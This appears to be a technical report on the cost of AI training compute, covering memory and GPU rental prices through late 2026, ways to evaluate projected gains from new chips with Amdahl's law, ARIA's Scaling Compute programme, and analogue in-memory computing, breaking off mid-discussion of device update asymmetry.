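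DRAM prices were still rising at the end of 2026. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) describes Samsung's fourth consecutive quarterly increase, with high-bandwidth and server memory rising most. For ordinary DRAM, TrendForce expected a rise of 10% to 15% in that quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts of smaller increases in 2027: 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

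The outlook for AI chips is worse. TrendForce expects HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, the B200's 192 GB would cost $4,600 to $8,400, and the upper figure is more than the whole chip costs to make today. How much more buyers would pay depends mostly on how Nvidia sets its prices. If it passed on only the extra cost, a $35,000 chip would become 5% to 16% more expensive. If it kept its margin at 82%, the price would rise by $10,000 to $31,000.

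DRAM supply looked unlikely to catch up with demand soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that the industry expected leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM for two to three quarters because they were restricting shipments. Large buyers have responded by reserving memory under contracts of three to five years, according to Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. Buyers without such contracts have to compete for the remaining supply.

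TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, with memory and flash storage taking 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If spending in 2025 was 100, the amount left for everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would be 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027, a fall in a year when total spending rose by half. That forecast seems too extreme to plan around, but even a much milder version would mean that a rise in AI spending bought far less additional compute than it appeared to.

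### Rental prices from 2023 to late 2026

H100 rental prices fell for more than two years before they rose. The figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and the price history published with it. Each range covers the middle half of the prices.

| Period | One-year contract, per hour | On-demand, per hour | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | – | $6.62 |
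| Oct–Dec 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| Oct 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| Jan 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| Mar 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| Apr 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

The midpoint price for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 54% utilisation, that raised the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP from about $9 million to $12 million. If chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, offsetting such an increase takes about 15 months.

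Rents rose, although most observers had expected them to keep falling because Blackwell chips did the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to the memory shortage and to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open models. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left fewer chips to rent. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

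Rents on newer chips rose again in the autumn. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that the B200's hourly price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 over the three months to early December, according to Ornn, which compiles indices from actual transactions. A B200 rented continuously at $8.92 would bring in $59,000 in nine months.

But by then prices had passed their peak. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives Ornn's seven-day average prices for 23 November. The B200 was at $9.07, down 8.8% from its high on 8 November, the H200 at $6.53, down 16%, and the B300 at $10.87, down 24% from mid-October. SpaceX, which rents out chips mostly on short contracts, had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX was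 offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

### Why the indices disagree

In mid-October, the transaction index that EconoTimes cited put the H100 at $2.74 an hour. A month later, Ornn's index put the H200 at more than twice that price, although the two chips have the same processor and differ mainly in memory. The indices must be measuring different kinds of deal. Each can show whether prices are rising or falling, but joining two of them into one series would create a price jump that never happened.

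SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month for its one-year contract index, and checks their answers against transactions. On-demand prices behave differently from contract prices because a provider usually sets a fixed price and lets the share of chips in use vary, changing the price only when too many chips are idle or none are left. During a shortage, the listed price can stay the same while the chips are impossible to get.

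The composite index combines listed prices, marketplace prices and contract surveys, and gives the largest cloud companies more weight. It fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose 38%, so a forecaster who relied on the index would have missed the shortage.

Contract length matters at least as much. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity:

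| Contract length | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Relative to a yearly ownership cost of $8.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million | 4.7 times |
| Three years | Over $20 million | Over 2.4 times |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million | 1.1–2.2 times |

The last column uses the Epoch AI cost given earlier for a GB200 data centre, so it is only approximate for sites with other chips. Some of the difference comes from timing, because companies that signed five-year contracts before the shortage locked in lower prices. Still, a developer able to commit for five years can pay less than half as much as one who needs a cluster for a single run.

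Longer rental contracts aren't always cheaper. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a forward curve, a set of expected future rental prices, from the data company Silicon Data. Some buyers feared shortages so much that they paid more than the current on-demand price to secure chips for longer.

### How scarcity keeps old chips in use

An owner keeps a chip running as long as its rent covers electricity and upkeep. Newer chips usually push that rent down every year until the old one is no longer worth its place in the data centre. If all rents rise by some factor and then decline at the old rate, the chip's working life increases by

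extra years = ln(new rent / old rent) / yearly rate of decline.

Given the 38% rise in H100 rents and the decline of 0.32 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed, the result is 0.324 / 0.32, or about one extra year. This result does not depend on the running cost.

That extra year lowers the amortised cost of a training run. If an H100 with its share of the server and network costs $31,250, spread evenly over its life, the hardware costs 71 cents an hour over five years and 59 cents over six. A 90-day run uses up 4.9% of the hardware's value with a five-year life and 4.1% with a six-year life.

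Some evidence suggests that H100s are lasting longer. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing their H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases through 2028. Financial analysts had previously criticised cloud companies for assuming a six-year life. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that lenders to the cloud company CoreWeave also assume six years, with no resale value at the end. It argues that a chip's value depends on what it earns after the first contract expires. The H200s that Anthropic gave up are therefore a useful test.

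The lower amortised cost can be misleading, though. If a company's H100 has an amortised cost of $1.17 an hour but could be rented out for $2.35, the company gives up $2.35 for every hour it uses the chip for training. When chips are scarce, a training run looks cheaper in the accounts even as the forgone rent rises. The amortised cost may be good enough for judging whether an established developer can afford a run, but the rental price is better for comparing training with other uses of the same chips.

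### What Chinese developers pay

American export controls have made compute more expensive in China by limiting which chips Nvidia can sell there. In late 2025, matching the peak performance of $100 million worth of GB300s would have taken about $730 million worth of H20 export chips. The H20 kept fast memory, so this comparison is fairer for training than for running finished models.

A rule allowing exports of the B30A, a Blackwell chip proposed for sale to China, could nearly eliminate the gap. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth, and warned that state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

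If a rule caps speed at a fixed level, the disadvantage of the capped chips also grows as other chips improve. In early 2024, the average dollar spent on AI chips worldwide bought three times as much performance as a dollar spent on H20s. By the third quarter of 2025, it bought seven times as much.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and new restrictions are closing off that route. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) suggests that this may free up chips for American developers in the short term. If so, part of the fall in rents in November happened because regulation shut out some renters, and that part is weak evidence of how much compute the world wants.

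### A temporary shortage or a lasting one

The rise in rents has two possible interpretations. The first is that chips are still improving as before, and buyers will benefit once supply catches up. This happened after the 2023 shortage, when rents on one-year H100 contracts fell by more than 40% in about two years. The weak market in late 2026 fits this pattern. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers had seen startups quietly trying to offload capacity.

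Demand also showed signs of slowing. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI output fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose, and that customers' spending on AI slowed sharply even as they used more of it. An economist at the payments company Ramp told him that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Cloud companies and AI developers can't keep paying higher rents indefinitely if their customers don't spend more.

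In the second interpretation, demand continues to grow fast enough for sellers to keep most of the gains from technical improvements. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. SemiAnalysis brokers rentals and sells price data, so it has an interest in a busy market, but rents on newer chips kept rising into the autumn. Even after rents fell in November, a B200 cost 40% more to rent than it had three months before.

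Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, also rejected the idea of a glut. He said that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk sells compute, so he has an interest in denying a glut. But if he is right, falling prices for smaller deployments are a poor guide to the cost of frontier training, which needs large, tightly connected clusters.

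Higher margins alone can't hold prices up for long. Suppose each dollar of production cost yields 30% more performance every year, and Nvidia raises its margin so that buyers get no more performance per dollar. Its margin would have to rise from 82% to 86% after one year and 95% after five. Well before then, more large customers would design their own chips or buy from Google. Memory makers and data-centre owners could raise their prices too, but they would face the same problem. Lasting demand is therefore more likely to delay the fall in prices by a few years than to stop it, unless something slow to expand, such as memory factories or electricity supply, keeps getting scarcer.

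Several measurements over the next year or two should help to decide between the two views:

| What to measure | If the shortage is temporary | If demand keeps outrunning supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per useful operation on the newest chips, at a fixed contract length | Falls with each generation | Stays level or rises |
| Renewal rents for H100s and H200s | Fall quickly as Rubin arrives | Stay near the previous contract's rate |
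| Price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory | Falls as new factories open | Holds, even with more supply |
| AI developers' revenue | Grows more slowly than their compute costs | Keeps pace with those costs |

Data on chips that customers have bought but not switched on would also help. 中财网 warns that chip production may outpace data-centre space. In that case, the price of chips could fall while the cost of renting them stayed high, because places to run them would be scarce.

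## Testing whether a new kind of chip would make training cheaper

The projected gains from some proposed chips are far larger than those Nvidia achieves with a new generation. Bramhavar (2023), in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, cites designs for analogue and optical chips with a projected efficiency more than 1,000 times that of existing hardware. This efficiency is measured in operations per joule, so a thousandfold gain does not make training 1,000 times cheaper. To estimate the change in dollars per FLOP, a forecaster has to work out which costs the gain reduces, how much of a training run it speeds up, and how far ordinary chips will have improved by the time the new one is on sale. The forecaster also has to check the projected gain, because a result from a simulation or a small test may not hold for training a large model.

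### Which costs the gain reduces

Energy made up 9% of hardware and energy costs in the training runs that Cottier and colleagues studied. Even a chip that used a hundredth of the energy would only cut this to 0.09% of the original total, so a dollar would buy about 10% more operations. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, which includes the cost of the building, electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost, or 7%.

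Using less power also saves on cooling, transformers and floor space. Epoch AI's inputs imply that the building and its equipment account for roughly another fifth of the yearly cost. So a chip that needed no power or cooling would save a little over a quarter of the yearly cost, if the computing hardware cost the same.

A more energy-efficient chip can also be slower. Suppose a machine uses a hundredth of the energy per operation but runs at a quarter of the speed for the same purchase price. The hardware cost of each operation quadruples, and since hardware was 91% of the original cost, the operation costs 3.6 times as much as before. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends comparing a new chip with the best digital hardware on both running time and energy. Several of its authors work for Normal Computing, a company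 that develops such chips.

Where developers can't get enough power, a more efficient chip is worth more than it saves on the electricity bill. theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat* reports that companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand to the main Texas grid, roughly 90% of it for data centres. The total is five times the most the grid has ever supplied. The state's governor ordered an audit of the requests in August 2026, so the total may well overstate what companies will build. In the same month PJM, a large American grid operator, proposed cutting power early in a shortage to big new sites without their own generation.

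For example, suppose a company has one megawatt of power and can't get more. A new chip does twice as much work per watt and costs the same per unit of computing speed. The company can then install twice as much computing hardware, which adds about $6 million a year to its costs. If it rents out the extra compute at the 2026 rate for three-year contracts, $20 million per megawatt per year, it gains about $14 million a year after those costs. If power were plentiful, the same chip would save only a little over $1 million a year in electricity and building costs.

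The $14 million is probably too high, because rents in 2026 also reflected a memory shortage that an efficient processor would not relieve, and because a large increase in supply would push rents down. But some buyers already compare hardware this way. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) ranks systems by how many AI agents they can serve per megawatt. Efficiency slightly lowers the cost of each operation, and it can greatly increase the number of operations that a limited power supply allows. A forecaster should estimate these two effects separately.

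### How much of the run gets faster

A chip that multiplies matrices 100 times as fast doesn't train a model 100 times as fast, because it leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect. If the new chip speeds up a share f of the running time by a factor k, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k).

If a chip speeds up 80% of the running time 100-fold, the whole run is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. A 1,000-fold speedup of the same part raises this only to 4.98, and no chip could get beyond 5 without speeding up the remaining 20%.

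The answer depends heavily on f. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) puts matrix multiplication at more than 99% of the computing time in a training step for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. This share excludes the time chips spend exchanging results, so it can overstate how much a specialised chip would help. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *Hiding Communication Cost in Distributed LLM Training via Micro-batch Co-execution* that communication took 34% to 55% of the time when 64 of Nvidia's A40 chips trained models together. That range is high because A40s have slow connections. *LM-SimBench* (2026) counts only the communication that did not overlap with computing, and gives typical figures of 11% to 17% for Nvidia's V100 and about 30% for Huawei's 910B3.

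| Measurement | Largest possible f | Overall speed-up from a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, computing time only | 99% | 50 times |
| V100 | 83–89% | 5.6–8.4 times |
| Huawei 910B3 | About 70% | 3.3 times |
| 64 A40s | 45–66% | 1.8–2.9 times |

The last three rows assume that the new chip speeds up everything except communication, which is generous.

Amdahl's law can also overstate the speed-up because chips do some of their communication while they compute. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds. The chip computes for 85 of these, exchanging data in the background for 25 of them, and then spends 15 on communication alone. If a new chip computes 100 times faster, Amdahl's law (with f = 0.85 and k = 100) gives a speed-up of 6.3. But computing now takes less than a millisecond, so almost all of the 25 milliseconds of background communication adds to the length of the step. The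 step takes about 40 milliseconds, and the true speed-up is 2.5.

But engineers can change f. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that the law assumes a fixed division of the work, which modern systems don't have. Wang and colleagues, for instance, rearranged training so that the chips exchanged data for one batch while computing another, and gained 12% to 40% on the A40s. A company selling a much faster processor would presumably pair it with a faster network. The forecaster can then use a higher f, but has to add the network's cost to the price of the machine.

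The speed-up turns into a cost as follows:

gain in operations per dollar = overall speed-up / (new hourly cost / old hourly cost).

A machine that trains 4.8 times as fast and costs twice as much an hour gives 2.4 times as many operations per dollar. The same law applies to claims about price, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. AI chips make up 44% of hardware and energy costs, so chips with the same performance at a hundredth of the price would give 1 / (0.56 + 0.0044), or 1.8 times as many operations per dollar.

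### What ordinary chips will have achieved by then

New chips take years to develop, and the chips they compete with keep improving. If performance per dollar keeps growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much performance in five years. A new chip that goes on sale then with 4.8 times the performance per dollar of today's hardware would offer about a third less per dollar than an ordinary chip. At the slower long-run rate of 30% a year, ordinary chips would offer 3.7 times as much per dollar after five years, and the new chip would be 29% ahead.

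A one-time gain G is worth a certain number of years of ordinary progress:

years = ln G / ln(1 + g),

where g is the yearly growth in price-performance.

| One-time gain per dollar | Years of progress at 30% a year | At 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 4.8 times | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| 100 times | 17.6 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 times | 26.3 | 17.3 |

Ordinary chips have made gains of this size. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016.

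Claims that a new chip saves energy should be compared with the existing trend in energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gain equals about 14 years of progress. At the slower pace mentioned earlier, a doubling every three years, it equals about 20 years.

This comparison can underrate the new chip if some of the ordinary progress would benefit it as well. Cheaper memory, better networks and faster training software might lower its costs as much as Nvidia's. In that case the forecaster should compare the new chip with only the improvements that wouldn't also benefit it.

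A one-time gain also raises the rate of progress only temporarily. If buyers switched gradually over ten years to a chip with 4.8 times the price-performance, the switch would multiply average price-performance by an extra 1.17 each year, raising annual growth from 49% to 74%. After that, growth would depend on how fast the new technology improved.

A comparison should use the same kind of price for both chips. A start-up may know only what its chip would cost to manufacture, whereas the usual figure for an Nvidia chip is its selling price. Nvidia sells the B200 for about 5.5 times what it costs to make, so a start-up whose chip was equally good and cost the same to make would appear to have a 5.5-fold advantage. The start-up could pass part of that on to customers by accepting a lower margin, but Nvidia could cut its margin too.

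### What the developers actually demonstrated

Most research on AI hardware is about inference, according to Bramhavar. Training also needs the backward pass, and it changes the parameters at every step, which is a problem for devices that wear out or are slow to rewrite. Training tolerates less rounding too, so a chip that runs a finished model accurately may be too imprecise to train one.

The other details of the test matter just as much:

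| What to check | How it can change the cost |
|---|---|
| Model size | A small model fits on one chip, while a frontier model needs thousands that exchange data constantly |
| Memory | Fetching a number from outside the chip can take hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it |
| Software | At 25% utilisation instead of 50%, each useful operation costs twice as much |
| Manufacturing yield | If 30% of chips work instead of 60%, each working chip costs about twice as much |
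| Measurement or simulation | A simulation may leave out noise, heat and faulty devices |

A claim that covers only a chip's arithmetic can leave out most of the hardware. Analogue and photonic chips, for example, need converters to turn digital numbers into voltages or light and back. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) treats the power and chip area of these converters as a central part of the overhead. Extrapolating from a small prototype is also risky. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) found that photonic designs don't scale linearly, and lists signal quality, manufacturing limits and sensitivity to heat among the obstacles.

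### ARIA's thousandfold target

The most ambitious public attempt to lower these costs is Scaling Compute, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. Bramhavar, an electrical engineer, has directed it from the start. In its call for proposals, *Scaling compute* (2024), ARIA set out to show that the hardware cost of training large AI models could be cut by a factor of more than 1,000 without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories. ARIA offered up to £42 million, including about £3 million for independent testing.

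As an example of the cost it wanted to reduce, ARIA cited a machine with 512 H100s that had completed a GPT training benchmark in 58.3 minutes. It put the total cost at £4.4 million. Most of that must be the cost of the machine, because an hour's use would cost only about $700 at the ownership cost of $1.42 per chip-hour. But £8,600 per chip is well below what H100s sold for. ARIA noted that its total was too low because it excluded network switches, optical cables and cooling. A thousandfold reduction would mean doing the same job on a machine that cost £4,400.

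Improving a single component could not make training a thousand times cheaper, because the costs that stay the same would have to be less than 0.1% of the original total. The network between servers is 17% of hardware and energy costs, so even if everything else became free, those costs would fall only 5.9-fold. ARIA's plan allowed for this by funding connections between chips as well as the chips themselves, and by requiring teams working on matrix multiplication to report efficiency for a whole system.

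ARIA also set a target for hardware that could invert a matrix, to within 1% accuracy, in a tenth of the time and with a thousandth of the energy of the best alternative. Standard training methods hardly use matrix inversion, so f is close to zero for them and the hardware would save almost nothing. ARIA argued that faster, lower-energy inversion could make other training methods worthwhile. The hardware's value therefore depends on whether those methods work well for large models.

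ARIA announced its 12 projects in *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024). Two are building software to simulate the speed, power and cost of future systems, and two are improving the connections between chips. The other eight are trying new ways of computing. Fractile, for example, is developing analogue matrix multiplication inside memory, and a team at Cornell University is designing training algorithms for imprecise analogue hardware. ARIA favoured hardware that existing CMOS factories could make, which reduces the manufacturing risk.

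### From training targets to inference racks

Less than a year after setting its targets, ARIA reconsidered them. Bramhavar (2025), in *Moving Targets in AI*, explained that OpenAI had released models that improved their answers by computing much more during inference, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published ways to train large models more cheaply on existing chips. He asked the 12 teams whether to replace the cost target with a hardware measure such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred a cost target, provided that it included all costs, because hardware specifications leave out too much of what makes a technology useful.

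Bramhavar also concluded that the programme needed continuous measurements of commercial hardware. If ordinary chips improved in value for money by 49% a year, they would become four times as good value between the March 2024 call and September 2027, when the benchmarking work is due to end. A technology that reached the original thousandfold target by then would be about 250 times as good value as competing hardware.

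The tender for this work, ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2025), offered up to £2 million for quarterly reports on pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. It ruled out repeating the full training of a large language model as too expensive, so estimates for frontier training have to rely on extrapolation. An earlier tender, *Scaling compute* (2024), had planned a final report comparing commercial hardware with the technologies ARIA funded. The sample schedule in the 2025 tender covers only the choice of models and the commercial baseline. The funded teams estimate their own manufacturing and energy costs and must justify them to ARIA.

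The main public benchmark so far is for inference. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes an ARIA-funded test by the University of Edinburgh, its supercomputing centre EPCC and Imperial College London. The test compares chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras on realistic tasks for AI agents, using both rental and purchase prices. The researchers found that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same". They time the whole system, including the ordinary processors that run an agent's tools, but haven't yet included measured energy use. The benchmark is a good model for testing a new chip, but none of the four companies is part of any of ARIA's 12 projects.

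ARIA has since put £50 million into testing whole racks of equipment, and the British government has added at least £20 million. According to ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab*, each rack will contain one unproven technology and run real models for real users, so that engineers can compare the whole rack with commercial systems. The lab aims to build a new rack every six months. The first cluster tests older and cheaper GPUs, the second tests a mixture of different chips, the third tests optical switches for the network, and the fourth tests an optical processor from Lumai.

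The procedure can be applied to Lumai's claims. According to ARIA's page, Lumai's technology cuts data-centre power use by 90% and processes 50 times as fast. If electricity is 7% of the cost, the power saving would reduce the total by about 6%, or by up to a quarter if the building shrinks in proportion. If the faster processing applies to 80% of the running time, the whole job would run 4.6 times as fast. That equals about four years of progress at 49% a year, provided the machine costs no more per hour. Both claims are about inference, and the rack should show how much of the gain remains in a working system.

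Rack tests address the weakness that Amdahl's law exposes, because they include the network, memory, software and cooling. *Scaling Compute*, ARIA's September 2026 account of the programme, acknowledges that a component's advantage may disappear or become more valuable in a full rack. It gives no measured reduction in the cost of training from any of the 12 projects. ARIA has also broadened its goal. The 2024 call specified the cost of training, but the programme page now refers to the cost of "AI hardware".

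Running inference on a rack of new chips doesn't test whether the chip can handle the backward pass, or whether thousands of the chips can train one model together. But cheaper inference would still reduce part of the cost of training, because reinforcement learning requires generating text. If generating text accounted for half the cost of training a model and became 100 times cheaper, the total would fall by almost half, even if the new chip could only run inference.

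## Analogue electronic chips

Analogue chips represent numbers with continuous physical quantities, such as voltages and currents, instead of ones and zeros. The most developed kind for AI is analogue in-memory computing, in which the devices that store a model's parameters also do the arithmetic. Engineers have run small, already-trained models on such chips, but training is much less advanced. The largest language model that researchers are known to have trained from scratch this way had 124 million parameters, and they simulated the analogue hardware on ordinary computers.

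### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

An analogue memory device is in effect a tiny adjustable resistor. Its conductance, G, measures how easily current flows through it. Ohm's law gives the current as

I = G × V,

where V is the voltage across the device. If the conductance stands for a weight and the voltage for an input, the current is their product.

Engineers arrange the devices in a grid. Each row wire carries one input voltage to every device in its row, and each column wire collects the current from every device in its column. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents flowing into the same wire add up, so the current at the end of a column is the sum of its products. Here is a two-by-two example, with conductances in microsiemens (µS):

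| Input voltage | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: 0.2 V | 10 µS | 30 µS |
| Row 2: 0.3 V | 20 µS | 5 µS |

Column 1 delivers 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 microamps, and column 2 delivers 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.5 microamps. The grid has multiplied a matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without fetching the weights. A 256 × 256 grid does 65,536 multiplications at once.

Conductance can't be negative, so Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, use two devices for each weight and subtract one current from the other. A weight of −20, for example, could be stored as 10 µS on one device minus 30 µS on a reference device.

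The rest of the computer is still digital. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design from IBM. Digital-to-analogue converters turn each input into a voltage, and analogue-to-digital converters turn each column's current back into a number. Digital circuits handle attention and everything else that isn't a multiplication by fixed weights.

### Where the energy saving goes

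By Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number from memory outside a digital chip takes roughly 500 picojoules, far more than multiplying it. A chip that generates text for a single user fetches every weight for each token and uses it once, so leaving the weights in place could save most of the energy. This would save less in training, because a GPU can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Spread over 2,000 tokens, 500 picojoules is 0.25 picojoules per use. A GPU also spends energy moving numbers inside the chip, and an analogue array could still reduce that.

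The converters use up part of the saving. A grid with n rows and n columns needs 2n conversions for about 2n² operations, or one conversion for every n operations. A GB200 running at its peak FP8 speed uses about 0.24 picojoules per operation. With a 64 × 64 grid, the converters alone would therefore use more energy than the GB200 if the average conversion took more than 15 picojoules (64 × 0.24). For a 256 × 256 grid, the break-even point is 61 picojoules.

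Despite their advantages, larger grids lose voltage along their longer wires. They also need more precise converters, because each column adds up more products and the possible sums are harder to tell apart. Büchel and colleagues note that the power and area of analogue circuits rise exponentially with precision. If each extra bit doubled a converter's energy, going from 8 bits to 12 would multiply it by 16. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) write that conversion can use more energy and chip area than the analogue computation itself. They call this problem the "ADC wall", after the abbreviation for analogue-to-digital converter.

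The devices also limit precision. Programming a device leaves its conductance slightly off target, each reading adds noise, and in some materials the conductance drifts over time. If the 20 µS device in the example fell to 19 µS, column 1 would deliver 7.7 microamps instead of 8, an error of 4%. A converter with steps of one microamp would add another error by rounding both the 8 and the 7.5 to 8.

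Large models also don't fit in one grid. Llama 3 405B is 16,384 numbers wide, so a square matrix of that width would fill 4,096 grids of 256 × 256. Each output would be the sum of 64 partial results, each needing its own conversion. The whole model would fill about six million grids. Reusing fewer grids would mean reprogramming them constantly, which Ulmann and colleagues say takes energy and time and wears out the devices.

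### Running finished models

In 2023 IBM described two chips that used phase-change memory, in which heat switches a material between a conductive crystalline state and a resistive glassy one. One chip, with 64 cores, correctly classified 92.8% of the images in a standard small-image test. IBM reported that the other achieved near-digital accuracy on speech recognition, using a network of 45 million weights spread over five chips. It also reported an efficiency of up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt for this chip. That is about three times the GB200's peak FP8 efficiency, which is far from a thousandfold advantage, though IBM's chip was made with a much older manufacturing process.

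Büchel and colleagues then tested whether language models could tolerate the noise they had measured on the 64-core chip. They simulated that noise in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has over 3 billion parameters. The model's average score on nine tests fell from 70.0% to 62.0%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.9% to 58.5%.

They recovered about half of the loss by training the model further on 20 billion tokens while adding random noise to its weights and limiting how large the weights could grow. The average score with noise rose to 66.2%, and the GSM8K score to 71.4%. The training took about 230 hours on 96 of Nvidia's older V100 GPUs. A digital version with 4-bit weights, prepared with an established method, scored 65.7%. Such an analogue chip should therefore be compared with a digital chip doing 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia already sells.

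Attention is harder to move into analogue memory because the numbers it uses, called keys and values, change with every token. Phase-change memory is too slow to rewrite and wears out too quickly for this. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit built around gain cells, which store a number as charge on a capacitor and can be rewritten in nanoseconds. The circuit turns each current into a pulse and times its length, so it doesn't need conventional analogue-to-digital converters. In simulation, a model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored about as well as the original on most tests.

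Leroux and colleagues estimated that the circuit would compute attention 300 times faster than an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and use 90,000 times less energy. The comparison favoured the circuit, since running only twelve small attention calculations at a time probably left most of the card idle. Digital control and routing used about two-thirds of the analogue design's energy. The estimate covers only attention, and eliminating the entire cost of attention would make training Llama 3 405B only about 4% cheaper.

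Noise remains a problem in newer work. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that errors in the stored keys and values do the most damage when they affect the first or most recent tokens of a text. An ordinary language model can't revise a token once it has produced it, so one mistake leads to others. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage several times. On a cluster of 16 analogue flash-memory chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as ordinary ones. This is some of the best evidence from real hardware, but the chips were running finished models, not training them.

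### Why training is harder

Training repeats three steps, and the grid can in principle do all of them. The forward pass works as in the example above. For the backward pass, the hardware applies the errors as voltages to the columns and reads the currents from the rows. With 0.1 V on column 1 and 0.2 V on column 2, row 1 delivers 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 microamps and row 2 delivers 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 microamps. The same devices thus multiply the errors by the transposed matrix, as the backward pass requires.

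The third step changes each weight in proportion to its input multiplied by its error. Gokmen and Haensch describe a way to do this for the whole grid at once, without a circuit to calculate each product. The rows and columns send random pulses, more often for larger numbers, and a device changes by one small step whenever a row pulse and a column pulse reach it together. If a row has a 50% chance of sending a pulse in each of ten time slots and a column has a 40% chance, their pulses will coincide about twice (10 × 0.5 × 0.4), so the device will change by about two steps.

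Unfortunately, most real devices don't move up and down by equal amounts. If r is the change the algorithm requests, the actual change is

r × F(w) − |r| × G(w),

where F and G depend on the device and on its present weight w. An ideal device has F = 1 and G = 0. In one of Gokmen and Haensch's examples, F is 1 and G is 1.66w. At a weight of 0.3, G is about 0.5, so a request for +0.01 produces only +0.005, and a request for −0.01 produces −0.015. The two requests should cancel, but the weight falls by 0.01.

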